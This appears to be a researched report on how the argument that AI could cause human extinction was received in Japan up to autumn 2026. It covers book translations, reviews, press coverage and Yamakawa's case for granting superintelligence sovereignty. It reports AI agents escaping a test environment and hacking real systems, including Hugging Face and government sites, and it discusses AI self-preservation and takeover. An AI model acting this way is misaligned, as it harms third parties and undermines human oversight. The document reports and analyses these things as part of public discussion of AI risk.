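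*超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* (Yamakawa 山川, 2024) accepts that superintelligence may arrive soon, that people may be unable to control it, and that this could threaten human survival. Yamakawa criticises existing alignment research for treating superintelligence as a mere tool. He argues that such a system may try to preserve itself and may react to its surroundings in ways that amount to pain or discomfort. He thinks consistency would then require people to recognise it as a new kind of being with its own dignity and sovereignty. He thinks "mutual alignment", in which both sides adjust to each other as equals, would be safer. AI modelled on the human brain could mediate, because it would think in a human way at close to the speed of a superintelligence.

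Humans and a superintelligence would not be equal parties to an agreement. People usually keep agreements partly because breaking them would hurt their own interests, and a far stronger party may have little to lose. Yamakawa is aware of this problem, and in *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* he expects superintelligence to put its own survival first. Granting it rights too early could also mean giving up the power to switch it off while people still have it. His best defence is that control may fail whatever people do, so somebody should prepare for that. He says humanity must "accept this risk and find hope for survival". A related essay, *Proposing human survival strategy based on the NAIA vision*, leaves more room for control by combining ethics that advanced AI would develop for itself with moderate alignment and with monitoring to prevent "AI betrayal".

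Yamakawa turned these ideas about coexistence into a campaign with his Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto of 13 June 2025. A month later the organisers held a meeting in Tokyo for people who were interested in the manifesto but concerned about signing it, according to *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*.

Japanese researchers were not prominent in the international appeals. None of the first fifty signers of the extinction statement came from a Japanese institution, though the full list is much longer. In a comment on the English-language forum LessWrong, Yamakawa offered several explanations for Japan's passivity. He suggested that polytheism and friendly robots in anime encourage people to see AI as a partner, and that employees avoid contradicting what they guess their superiors want. He also suggested that Japanese discussions favour concrete cases over abstract strategy, and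 that flexible regulation tends to delay action on distant dangers. Finally, he thought that many people underestimated how feasible AGI was, and that a risk as large as extinction was hard to see as real. Murakami had suggested almost the reverse, that unfamiliar risks look larger than they are.

These are one participant's impressions, but some of them fit what his colleagues said. Matsuo preferred industrial uses to the singularity, Murakami wanted flexible guidelines, and Kurihara imagined AI as a partner. Disbelief in AGI is a weaker explanation for this group, since Son, Matsuo and Kurihara all expected very capable machines. Yamakawa's last two reasons were that foreigners expect little of Japan in this field and that most of the debate takes place in English. He also made part of his own case in English, on a forum that few Japanese readers were likely to see.

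## What happened when AI risk books appeared in Japanese?

Hiroshi Yamakawa had said that the dominance of English was one reason Japan was passive about AI risk. The Tokyo publisher Hayakawa partly removed that obstacle in April 2026 by publishing a translation of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which the Americans Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill every person on Earth. It competed with a sceptical American book about AI that came out in Japanese the same month, an exposé of OpenAI that followed in July, and several books by Japanese writers. The Asahi's reviewers praised the sceptical book and the exposé, which both focus on the danger from people and companies. In October, while AI accidents were in the news, Hayakawa cut the price of the e-book of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to 99 yen for three days.

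### Earlier translations

The argument that AI could cause human extinction was available in Japanese years before ChatGPT. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in *Superintelligence*, which appeared in Japanese in 2017, and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* followed in 2021. At the time, most Japanese discussion of AI was about jobs and the singularity predicted for 2045.

After the warnings of 2023, Japanese publishers turned to two better-known authors. In September 2024 Nikkei's book-publishing arm released *The Coming Wave* by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the writer Michael Bhaskar. The Japanese subtitle includes the words "Contain AI". Suleyman argues that AI and synthetic biology will become cheap and spread widely, as useful technologies always have, and that governments must contain them without becoming surveillance states. He worries mostly about how people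 will use them, and he complains that talk of the singularity has distracted his colleagues from more immediate problems.

Kawade Shobo Shinsha published *Nexus*, by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, in two volumes in March 2025, the second subtitled "The AI Revolution". Harari, who had signed the pause letter, describes AI as the first technology that can make decisions and come up with ideas by itself, and explains why its goals may differ from its makers'. But he treats this as one danger among several in a long history of information, and gives at least as much attention to how AI could help dictators or break up democratic debate. His main remedy is institutions that can find and correct their own mistakes.

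Both books are alarming, but they describe a dangerous technology that a well-run society might still manage. Ray Kurzweil's hopeful sequel to *The Singularity Is Near*, the other notable translation of those years, does the same. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anyone can manage superintelligence with today's methods. Correcting mistakes as they appear, as Harari recommends, would not help if the first serious mistake killed everybody. Harari is also so popular that even very large sales of *Nexus* would be weak evidence of how many Japanese readers were interested in AI risk.

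### The argument and its Japanese title

Yudkowsky and Soares lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the American edition of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they cannot predict how humanity would die but are certain that it would.

The argument starts where Russell's does, with companies that train systems they do not understand. Ma Siwei (马四维), who summarised the book in a Chinese-language newsletter, compares such a system to a foetus growing in a greenhouse of data and computing power. Once the system is far cleverer than humans, the drives it has picked up will lead it to push people aside or get rid of them. Profit encourages companies to keep going anyway, and they may hand the later stages of the research to AI. Engineers normally learn from failure, but nobody would survive this one. Yudkowsky and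 Soares therefore want governments to stop the race by treaty.

The book makes a stronger claim than the 2023 extinction statement. The statement called for reducing the risk of extinction, which people could support even if they thought the chance was one in a hundred. Yudkowsky and Soares say that extinction will happen by default. To agree, a reader has to accept three uncertain claims: that companies can build superintelligence, that its drives will go wrong, and that nobody will correct them in time. Someone who doubts any of these can reject the book's conclusion and still have good reason to sign the statement.

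Hayakawa's title is 超知能AIをつくれば人類は絶滅する (*Chōchinō AI o tsukureba jinrui wa zetsumetsu suru*), "If we build superintelligent AI, humanity will go extinct". The verb for "build" has no subject in the Japanese, so the "anyone" of the original title is lost. The translation here adds "we" only because English needs a subject.

The Japanese title loses the word "anyone," which contains most of the book's case against racing. The English title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, implies that a careful company would kill people as surely as a careless one, and that a country gains nothing by getting there first. This is an argument against both Yutaka Matsuo's worry that Japan had fallen behind and Masayoshi Son's wish for SoftBank to lead the world in superintelligence. A Japanese reader has to open the book to learn that a superintelligence made in Japan would be no safer than an American or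 Chinese one.

The Japanese title is clearer in other ways. It says what "it" is, which the English editions leave to their subtitles. The American subtitle is *Why Superhuman AI Will Kill Us All*, while Penguin's page for the British edition gives the milder *The Threat to Humanity of Superintelligent AI*. Hayakawa kept the certainty of the American subtitle and chose *zetsumetsu*, the word for the extinction of a species. That word is more detached than "dies", though. "Everyone dies" reminds readers that they and their children are included, while the extinction of humanity sounds more like a topic in biology.

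Other writers soon used the vaguer word *metsubō* (ruin or downfall) in place of *zetsumetsu* (extinction). A headline about the October sale used *metsubō* in the title, although the article itself used *zetsumetsu*. Kodansha, one of Japan's largest publishers, used *metsubō* in the headlines of two promotions for its own AI books that autumn. The writers seem to have treated the two words as synonyms, so a Japanese headline with *metsubō* may well refer to the death of everybody.

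The title bothered foreign readers too. Williams (2026), in *Book review*, a post on a British environmental blog, called it "hyperbolic" and had not planned to read the book. Ma found the title shocking but did not think it was a marketing trick. The Spectator ran a hostile review, *The end is nigh* (Ball, 2025), under a line that dismissed the book as a blend of "third-rate sci-fi, low-grade tech analysis and bad geopolitical assessment". Ball still granted that Yudkowsky is not a crank whom people can safely ignore, since he was one of the first to take superintelligence seriously and helped DeepMind's founders meet their first funder. Readers in Japan may also be quick to dismiss the book as science fiction, since Hayakawa is a leading publisher of the genre there.

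### Three days at 99 yen

Hayakawa sold the e-book for 99 yen, about 96% below the usual 2,640 yen, from 2 to 4 October 2026 in Amazon's Kindle store and on its own site. ASCII.jp's *今だけ99円！急げ！！AI暴走時代の必読書『超知能AIをつくれば人類は滅亡する』限定値引き* (2026) reported the offer on the first morning and called the book essential reading for "the age of runaway AI". The reporter attributed the "emergency price cut" to a series of AI incidents and the wider discussion of AI safety that followed, but did not quote Hayakawa on the reason.

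The article is cheerful and opens with "I've heard the whole story: humanity will perish", a line that Japanese internet users have long repeated as a joke about doomsday comics. The reporter calls the title sensational, like that of a book of prophecy, but recommends the book as an introduction to what is precarious about AI development today. The article is friendlier to the book than Ball or Williams were, but it is a few paragraphs of shopping news on a site that may earn a commission when readers buy, so it is poor evidence of what Japanese critics thought of the argument.

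Hayakawa had used the same price two weeks earlier in a comics sale, *ハヤコミ新刊発売！ まとめ読みセール* (2026), which offered two comics for 99 yen and the rest of the range at half price. One of the two was the first volume of a series whose fourth volume had just come out, and a nearly free first volume can pay for itself if readers go on to buy the others. That doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which has no second volume. In late November, Hayakawa's *上下巻1000ページが止まらない。『マイボディ・オン・ザ・ムーン』Kindle限定50%OFFセール開催中* (2026) announced a more typical discount on a hit science fiction novel that the publisher had reprinted within four days of release. At 50% off, each of its two volumes was 1,210 yen.

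Compared with these two sales, 99 yen was very low for a new full-length book. The price fits ASCII.jp's explanation that the news prompted the cut. It would also fit if Hayakawa wanted to sell as many copies as possible while people were talking about the subject, and the publisher may have had both motives. Many people buy a 99-yen book and never open it, so the number of downloads isn't a good measure of how many people read it. At least one reader took the argument seriously. Kyohei Mizutani, a former Google consultant, wrote in *AIは本当に危険？* (2026) that he could not refute it head-on.

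A much calmer book, *Hito to AI* ("Humans and AI") by Daisuke Okanohara, president of the AI company Preferred Networks, has a firmer sales figure. Iwanami published it in paperback in July 2026. By the end of October it was in its seventh printing, with 55,000 copies, according to Sakura (2026), *岡野原大輔「ヒトとＡＩ」*, a review for the Asahi's column on books that are selling well. Someone at Iwanami told the paper that buyers wanted an overall picture of how AI would change society. At 1,034 yen, it cost well under half the normal price of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, so comparing their sales would partly measure price. Still, 55,000 copies in about three months shows that a Japanese book on AI could do well that year without a warning of human extinction on its cover.

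### Two American rivals in the Asahi

Soshisha published the Japanese edition of *AI Snake Oil*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, on 27 April 2026. Snake oil is fake medicine, and the book is mainly about companies that sell AI for jobs it cannot do, such as predicting which people will commit crimes. The Japanese title, 『AI過大評価社会』, means "The Society That Overrates AI", which extends the criticism from the sellers to everyone who believes them.

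Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss extinction. They describe AI progress as a ladder, on which each rung makes computers useful for a wider range of tasks. People have already climbed several rungs and adapted each time, so Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason to expect a single moment when machines escape control. They also doubt the familiar story of a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole world into them, arguing that a system too stupid to understand what its owner wanted would be too stupid to conquer anything. They think people who misuse AI are the greater danger, and that society should strengthen its defences against them instead of trying to keep the technology in a few hands.

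The point about paperclips works against a machine that misunderstands its orders, but the machine Yudkowsky and Soares describe may know exactly what people want and still pursue something else, because training gave it other drives. The ladder is a better objection. If each new system is only a little more capable than the last, engineers may see bad drives while they can still correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that engineers can learn little from a system too weak to escape about one that is strong enough. Much of the disagreement is about whether what engineers learn from one system still applies to the next.

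Eisaku Ide, an expert on public finance at Keio University, did not go into this when he reviewed the book for the Asahi on 1 August in *「AI過大評価社会」書評* (2026). Ide admits that he finds it convenient to check basic facts with AI, but also a little creepy, because he depends on it more and more while the basic questions stay open. His questions build from who owns the data, to whether hackers could take over government systems, to whether people will lose their jobs, and finally to whether AI might come to rule human beings. The headline promises a "clear answer" to the last one.

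Ide answers that AI has no power to decide its own future, that its course depends on the morals and good sense of the people who use it, and that "human hope" can rest only with humans. This is a fine principle for deciding who should take responsibility. As a reply to the extinction argument, it assumes what it needs to prove, since Yudkowsky and Soares say that companies are about to build machines that do choose their own course. Ide has room for only a few hundred words, and the book argues the point at greater length. But an Asahi reader who saw only the review would be told that experts had settled the question without being told how.

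Ide reports that some AI firms exploit workers and try to turn regulation to their advantage by setting up barriers that only a few companies can pass. A reader who accepts this has reason to be suspicious when the heads of AI companies warn of extinction and ask for rules. It is harder to suspect Yudkowsky and Soares of seeking such an advantage, because they don't sell AI and their treaty would stop the largest companies first.

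The exposé was Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*. Toyo Keizai published the 600-page Japanese edition on 15 July 2026. Hao, an American journalist, follows OpenAI from its origins as a non-profit through the brief dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. Sachi Takaya, a sociologist at the University of Tokyo who studies migration, reviewed the book on 5 September in *「Empire of AI」書評 世界に影響及ぼす業界の実態は* (2026) for 好書好日, the Asahi's book site. Takaya thinks Hao's most important idea is her comparison of AI companies to an empire. The companies take text from the internet, pay workers in Africa and South America very little to label data, and use up land, electricity and water for their data centres.

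Takaya comes closer than Ide to the concerns of Yudkowsky and Soares. The review begins with the fear that a few companies' pursuit of AGI could endanger people and society, and Takaya later writes that these companies put off safety work in the name of development. Takaya does not explain what might go wrong as a result. The review also leaves out one of Hao's more awkward points for people who warn of extinction. In the book, Hao describes belief in an all-powerful AI, whether hopeful or fearful, as something like a faith that has helped OpenAI's leaders argue that they must build such an AI before somebody worse does.

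Hao's proposals also differ from those of Yudkowsky and Soares. Takaya explains that Hao does not oppose AI itself, and ends with projects such as the revival of minority languages, where the people involved give their consent and keep control. Hao wants to redistribute power over AI. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that this makes no difference to superintelligence, because a machine that nobody can control is equally dangerous whoever holds it. But a treaty against superintelligence would do nothing for the data workers, whose employers could carry on with the AI they already have, and it is possible to support both the treaty and Hao's proposals.

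Takaya also says more about Japan than the other reviewers do, describing a country that is rushing into AI development and investment with a mix of geopolitical worry and a feeling that it has fallen behind. Takaya recommends Hao's book to help readers judge the situation calmly. Matsuo held almost the opposite view, that Japan's problem was being late and that it should fix this by adopting AI faster.

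### Kodansha sells both the answer and the alarm

Kodansha used the extinction claim to sell two books that autumn. The headline of its 10 September 2026 promotion begins with a denial, *超知能は人類を滅亡させない* (2026), "Superintelligence will not destroy humanity". The text beneath quotes the phrase "superintelligent AI will drive humanity extinct" and rejects it. The wording is so close to the title of Hayakawa's book that it looks like a direct reply.

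The book is almost certainly *AGI* (『ＡＧＩ 人間を超える知能は文明をいかに変容させるか』), subtitled "How Will Intelligence Beyond the Human Transform Civilisation?" It appears in softantenna's *【30%OFF】講談社 AIブームの「その先」へ。 いま知るべきAGI（汎用人工知能）最前線フェア(11/26まで)*, a notice of a Kodansha e-book sale. According to the promotion, the time has come to "redesign" civilisation. It offers decision-makers a principle by which people and AGI could live together, and a strategy and policies for Japan. It treats the arrival of AGI as settled and raises the question of what will be left for human beings to do.

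This answer has the same weakness as Yamakawa's plan for coexistence, and it is less candid, because Yamakawa admits the danger while Kodansha's promotion begins by ruling out extinction. Redesigning schools and laws for a world with superintelligence is sensible if the superintelligence respects them, but the redesign gives it no reason to. The promotion is also as confident that humanity will not go extinct as Yudkowsky and Soares are that it will. If Kodansha thought Yudkowsky and Soares had overstated their case, it could have said only that extinction is not certain.

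On 24 October Kodansha published *「AIで人類滅亡？ そんなバカな」と思っている人へ…まもなく始まる「AGI時代」の必読書*, in which one of its editors recommends a book to people who think "AI will destroy humanity? Don't be silly." The editor begins with two public warnings from early September, one by an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned, and says a decade is coming that will decide humanity's future. The neuroscientist Kenichiro Mogi, the business writer Shu Yamaguchi and the engineer and politician Takahiro Anno also recommend the book.

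The description fits *Chinō Bakuhatsu* (『知能爆発』, "Intelligence Explosion"), another title in the same sale. An intelligence explosion might happen if AI became good enough at AI research to improve itself, with each better version speeding up work on the next. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a similar idea when they suggest that AI could carry out the last steps to superintelligence. The idea matters to the dispute about the ladder because people would have much less time to adapt if AI were making the improvements. The subtitle is an open question about what AGI is and "what will happen to humanity".

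One publisher can print authors who disagree, and the two advertisements are weaker evidence of what the books argue in detail than of what Kodansha's staff thought about the public. In September the staff expected readers to have heard the extinction claim and to want relief from it. In October they still expected many people to find the claim ridiculous, but thought those people might now buy a book to find out why others disagreed. The sale, which ran until 26 November, was less focused. Its theme was "the AGI front line", but the first three books in softantenna's notice are a biography of the computing pioneer Alan Turing and two machine-learning textbooks from 2017. Further down is an older paperback whose subtitle is a question about whether AI is "the enemy of humanity".

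### What the reviewers left out

Japanese experts who published on AI in 2026 mostly wrote about dangers other than extinction. Satoshi Kurihara's book on AI ethics also appeared that spring. In *AI Ethics*, an essay of 20 April about the book, Kurihara (2026) worries that people who rely too much on AI will lose the ability to think for themselves. He had also warned of losing control in 2024, but this essay begins with dependence. In June, Toru Nishigaki published a sequel to his 2018 book. When Yamamoto reviewed the earlier book, the fears he mentioned were unemployment and a surveillance society. On its page for the new one, *生成AIは、われわれに幸福をもたらすのか？* (2026), Kodansha asks whether generative AI is a stroke of luck for humanity "or else...", and promises a "third way" between embracing AI and rejecting it.

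Okanohara's *Hito to AI* offered readers more comfort. Osamu Sakura, who reviewed it for the Asahi, says it stresses what humans have and AI lacks, above all emotions and a personal stake in what happens. He writes that AI's rapid progress had left people gasping, and that it was a pleasure to feel their dignity return. He found the last part severe, since Okanohara wants to redesign work, education and institutions from the ground up, and Sakura wonders whether people can manage it. The review came out on 31 October, weeks after Hayakawa's emergency sale, and does not mention extinction.

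Sakura's relief is understandable, but it is not a rebuttal of the argument. Like Shun'ichi Amari's discussion of consciousness, it concerns feelings, and the machine that Yudkowsky and Soares fear does not need feelings to be dangerous.

In their Asahi reviews, Ide, Takaya and Sakura all accept that AI will keep improving and will change society deeply. Ide and Takaya both distrust the companies that make it. All three then discuss choices that people still have to make about morals, power or institutions. Ide raises the possibility that a machine could take those choices away, but none of the three examines it. One newspaper chose all three reviewers, a specialist in public finance, a sociologist and a scholar of science and society, so they cannot represent Japanese critics in general. They were also reviewing other books, so Ide and Takaya could hardly rebut Yudkowsky and Soares in passing.

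The ASCII.jp reporter who wrote about Yudkowsky and Soares accepts that AI development is precarious, but jokes about their prediction of extinction and doesn't endorse it. The article mentions their warning about the race to build superintelligence, but not their call for a treaty to end it. Readers therefore learn that everyone may die, but not what Yudkowsky and Soares think governments should do. Japan's government had a particular reason to be interested in the proposal, because it had led the G7's talks on rules for advanced AI in 2023.

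## Why did extinction talk spread in autumn 2026?

Japanese news sites had been carrying extinction warnings for almost a month when Hayakawa cut the price of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in early October. The new warnings came from inside Anthropic, an American AI company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned on 8 September and wrote that AI might kill everyone within a few years. Four days later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. The dates suggest that foreign news prompted the extinction talk in Japan, while reports that AI agents had broken into real computer systems made the warnings easier to believe.

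### Coxon's resignation reaches Japan

Coxon announced his resignation on X, writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ..." (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit in private that they are afraid. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, and a third Anthropic researcher also spoke out that night. Huamani reported for the Associated Press that Coxon's complaint also covered Anthropic's competitors (*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026).

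By the next day the post had over 115 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributed the panic to millions of people learning that leading AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far more. The belief was not new, as Amodei and Sam Altman had signed the extinction statement three years earlier. But the statement gave no date, and its most famous signers kept their jobs or, like Geoffrey Hinton, were near retirement. Coxon named a decade and quit two months before his shares in the company would have vested, as he told Axios in *Scoop* (2026).

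One of the first Japanese reports appeared on 11 September in Akahata, the Japanese Communist Party's daily paper. *「超知能」ＡＩが"人類滅亡招く"* ("'Superintelligent' AI 'will bring humanity's downfall'", 2026) introduces Coxon as a 27-year-old from Britain. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on work that included pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

The article's opening sentence is stronger than Coxon's post. In it, he warns that the development of superintelligence "will bring about" the end of humanity by the end of the 2020s. Coxon had reported what AI developers believe might happen, but a reader who stopped after the first sentence would have taken it for a flat prediction. A later quotation is more faithful, with a verb form that means "could well kill". The article also omits his insistence that the warning was "not a marketing stunt", which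 would have been useful to Japanese readers because critics soon accused the industry of staging one.

Akahata nevertheless gave more of the argument than Jiji had in its May 2023 report on Hinton. In Akahata's translation, Coxon expects the technology to overtake human intelligence soon, hack everything, transform every field overnight and acquire real power and resources. This explains how an AI could become able to kill people but not why it would, a step that Stuart Russell's argument includes. Akahata also reported that Coxon proposed strong measures, such as a temporary ban on development.

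### Amodei asks for the brakes

Amodei published his appeal on 12 September. The next morning, the business news site Toyo Keizai Online ran a translated Bloomberg report, *｢われわれはAIモデルの能力向上ペースを減速させなければならない｣アンソロピックのアモデイCEOが警鐘* (2026), whose headline quotes him as saying "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve. Akahata followed on 15 September with *ＡＩ開発 減速呼び掛け* (2026), "A call to slow AI development", and added a line about AI exceeding human control.

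TV Asahi, a national commercial network, published a longer article on its website the same day. Its New York bureau chief wrote *「AIが制御できなくなる」開発者たちが踏み始めたブレーキ* (2026), "'AI will become uncontrollable': developers begin to step on the brake". Amodei had said that AI might be able to take over the entire internet within six months to a year. The bureau chief explains the urgency by saying that human researchers used to set the speed of progress, but AI now helps to build better AI, which helps to build the next version.

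Most of the second half is about the obstacles to slowing down. A company that slows down alone has no guarantee that its rivals will follow, and a country that slows down may lose to China, which was President Trump's reply to the proposal. The bureau chief reports these doubts but sides with Amodei, writing that now is the time to brake once and buy time. This is an unusually clear endorsement from a correspondent for a big Japanese broadcaster. Japan has no role in this account, in which the companies are American, the rival is China, and the meeting that matters is a summit between the United States and China. Akahata's article of 11 September does not mention Japan either.

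Other Japanese outlets covered the same events. The writer yomoyomo linked to many of their reports in an essay of 7 October for the technology site WirelessWire, *AI破滅論と『終末ファシズム』、そしてアポカロプティミストとして生きること* (2026). They include a report on Coxon's resignation in the Japanese edition of WIRED and a Gigazine report of 14 September on the support for Amodei from Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. Yomoyomo also cites a Mainichi report of 17 September for the suspicion that the slowdown was a way to shut out rivals, so at least one national daily took up the story within days. No NHK report or newspaper editorial on Coxon has been found, and it is unknown how much of the extinction talk reached people who get their news mainly from television or print.

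Writers still had not settled on one word for the danger. Akahata used *metsubō* (ruin or downfall), and TV Asahi used *zetsumetsu* (biological extinction) for what seems to be the same warning by the same man. When Anthropic told investors about a risk to human existence in its share offering prospectus, the translators at AFPBB News chose a third word, *kaimetsu* (壊滅), which means devastation and can also describe a city after an earthquake. They added a note in brackets to the summary of *米アンソロピック、IPO目論見書でAIの「人類壊滅リスク」警告* (2026), explaining that this meant a risk "threatening existence". The headline has no such note, and a reader could take *kaimetsu* to mean a disaster with survivors.

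### AI agents that broke into real systems

The warnings came during a series of security incidents. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task of many steps by itself, for instance by running programs and visiting websites. In July, an OpenAI agent being tested for its hacking ability escaped its controlled environment and got into the real systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Gigazine had reported the incident by 22 July.

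More cases followed, and yomoyomo lists them with growing disbelief:

- Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during experiments.
- Google's Gemini hacked other companies during tests, and Google kept quiet about it.
- An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health insurance site, and 84 days passed before anyone notified the Australians.
- OpenAI agents interfered with the sites of three American government bodies and tried to force their way into a United Nations site by guessing passwords.

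Yomoyomo asks whether OpenAI is an international hacking group, and admits to being too numb by now to be surprised by a claim that AI might make humanity extinct. News of the incidents made the idea sound less outlandish, but it did not persuade yomoyomo that extinction was likely.

Japanese writers called the incidents *bōsō* (暴走), a word used for runaway trains and cars and for people who act recklessly. It is the usual Japanese equivalent of an AI "going rogue", though it implies less about motive. TV Asahi's bureau chief wrote that this *bōsō* was already a reality, then went straight on to discuss Coxon's fear of extinction.

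The incident is connected to the extinction argument, but less directly than the article suggests. OpenAI wanted its agent to show how well it could hack, but only inside the test, and the agent kept hacking outside it. That supports the first step in the argument, that a trained system may pursue a task in ways its makers did not want. It isn't evidence for the later steps, that a system will resist being switched off and be clever enough to succeed.

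The incidents also gave sceptics a more ordinary danger to worry about. On 23 September, MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition published *AIは人類を滅ぼすのか？* (Huckins, 2026), "Will AI destroy humanity?", a translation of an American article from five days earlier. In it, AI reporter Grace Huckins and senior AI editor Will Douglas Heaven take questions from subscribers, beginning with "Am I going to die?"

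Huckins answers that everyone will die eventually, and that AI could well be the cause for some people, since drones with AI already kill people in Ukraine and a cyberattack on a hospital may soon cause deaths. Huckins considers it unlikely that AI will kill everybody, but finds it unsettling how often the people who expect this have been right about AI's abilities and the difficulty of making it behave. The second answer rules out everybody dying and compares the idea to apocalyptic science fiction, but leaves open the possibility that swarms of AI agents might attack vital infrastructure, a scenario that "no longer" feels as absurd as it once did. The magazine thus gave Japanese readers two different answers about whether Coxon was right, and both treated AI-assisted cyberattacks as the nearer threat.

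### Critics of the doom-sayers

Much of the Japanese criticism that autumn was about motives. Yomoyomo's essay begins with Daniel Roher's documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which had just appeared on Netflix in Japan. When his wife becomes pregnant, Roher sets out to learn what sort of world their child will live in. Researchers who rank AI with pandemics and nuclear war frighten him, and optimists cheer him up. Finally, he questions Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. When asked to promise that things will go well, Altman immediately replies that this is impossible. Amodei says the train will not stop and will run over anyone who stands in front of it.

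Yomoyomo was surprised when Amodei asked for a slowdown in September and his competitors agreed within days. Yomoyomo suspects them of *pojishon tōku* ("position talk"), a Japanese term for arguing whatever suits one's interests. If the heads of AI companies know that nobody can stop the race, they lose nothing by calling for restraint. Strict rules could keep out newer companies, and a joint slowdown among the leading American companies might amount to a cartel. Yomoyomo also thinks that warnings of extinction have become a kind of sales pitch, because they imply that the product is very powerful.

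Amodei's two statements are easier to reconcile than the essay suggests. Someone who thinks one company cannot stop AI development alone has good reason to ask all of them to slow down together. TV Asahi's bureau chief described the same dilemma. But every company can also use this reasoning to excuse carrying on in the meantime, and outsiders can judge a company's sincerity only by what it does.

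Masayuki Hatta, a commentator whom yomoyomo quotes, applies this test to Anthropic's prospectus. Companies list risks in a prospectus because they must disclose them to investors, and because doing so may protect them in later lawsuits. A sentence about human survival therefore does not prove that the company takes safety seriously. Hatta asks why Anthropic keeps developing a technology it calls so dangerous, and why it was seeking up to 100 billion dollars from investors to do so. Hatta could find no concrete step that the company had taken to follow up on Amodei's September appeal.

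The sales-pitch theory is a strong reason to distrust Anthropic, but it doesn't do much to discredit the warning, since a company can exploit a real danger. The theory also fits Coxon badly, because he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He could still be wrong, as people sometimes make sacrifices for beliefs that turn out to be false.

The title of yomoyomo's essay pairs "AI doom" with "end times fascism", the writers Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor's term for a politics in which rich and powerful people expect a catastrophe and prepare to survive it themselves instead of preventing it. The comparison suggests a worry beyond salesmanship. If people come to see disaster as fate, they may hand more power to the few who claim they can manage it. Toru Nishigaki gave a similar warning in 2018 about a rich few who secretly steer AI. But Coxon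 and Hubinger were arguing against fatalism, and a temporary ban would have taken power away from their own employer.

### Mizutani and "AI anxiety"

In late October Kyohei Mizutani posted a long text on X titled "I'm tired of thinking about the future of AI, so for now I've written down everything I'm thinking". By early December it had more than 2.1 million impressions, far below the 115 million views for Coxon's post. An impression only means that the post appeared on someone's screen, so many fewer people will have read it. Even so, Mizutani wrote in a 3 December article for the book site of Nikkei's publishing arm that the response had astonished him.

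Mizutani, head of AI at a Japanese start-up, had previously worked for Google and a foreign maker of AI chips. He had heard that AI might wipe out humanity, but it sounded to him like a conspiracy theory and he paid little attention. Then he read Yudkowsky and Soares and found he could not reply that humanity would "absolutely" never perish. This shocked him enough to start reading more widely.

Even someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand cannot say it will "absolutely never" happen. Mizutani had moved from dismissing the danger to taking it seriously, which is enough to support the 2023 extinction statement but far short of agreeing with Yudkowsky and Soares.

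Mizutani says he wrote the post mainly for the people closest to him, above all his wife. It spread much further, and he felt bad when some younger readers told him it had made them anxious about the future. He wrote the December article, which recommends five books, partly to make up for this, and he promises in it neither to stir up fear nor to be too optimistic. He lists Yudkowsky and Soares's book first and recommends it to anyone who will read only one. He reassures readers that they don't have to finish every thick book and can enjoy the passages about the far future and outer space simply as good reading.

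The headline describes the list as five books for facing "AI anxiety" (AI不安, *AI fuan*). In their introduction, the editors use the term for the idea that progress in AI endangers humanity's survival, which they say people are encountering more and more often. But *fuan* ordinarily covers any unease, so a newspaper that reports "AI anxiety" may mean either fear of extinction or other worries, such as those about work or fraud.

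Calling the danger an anxiety also presents it as a feeling for readers to live with or get over, rather than a risk from the machine that people should reduce. Mizutani does want his readers to understand the danger, and the first book he chose demands an international treaty. But people naturally respond to a headline about anxiety by reading something to feel steadier, not by seeking the ban Coxon had asked for.

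### Was there a Japanese campaign?

No Japanese street protest, petition or campaign group against superintelligence is known from the autumn of 2026. Small ones may well have existed, since the national news can easily miss a demonstration by a few dozen people. The closest thing to an organised movement remains Hiroshi Yamakawa's Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto of 2025, whose supporters are preparing to live with superintelligence rather than trying to prevent it.

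The press coverage gave readers little idea of what they could do. Akahata reported that Coxon's post had led to calls for regulation in the American Congress and that OpenAI had proposed binding safety rules for the United States. The paper belongs to a party with seats in Japan's parliament, but its article included no demands of the Japanese government. To Japanese readers who had just read that AI might kill everyone by 2030, the decisions seemed to lie with a few companies in California and two presidents.

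### Three explanations and the dates

Foreign news, security incidents and the daily use of AI could each explain why extinction talk spread in autumn 2026. The dates of the main events fit foreign news best.

| Event in 2026 | Japanese coverage |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agent breaks into Hugging Face, July | Gigazine, 22 July |
| Coxon resigns, 8 September | Akahata, 11 September |
| Amodei calls for a slowdown, 12 September | Toyo Keizai Online, 13 September; TV Asahi, 15 September |
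| American edition of MIT Technology Review answers readers, 18 September | Japanese edition, 23 September |
| Financial Times reports on Anthropic's prospectus, 29 September | AFPBB News, 29 September |
| Mizutani's post, late October | Mizutani's reading list, 3 December |

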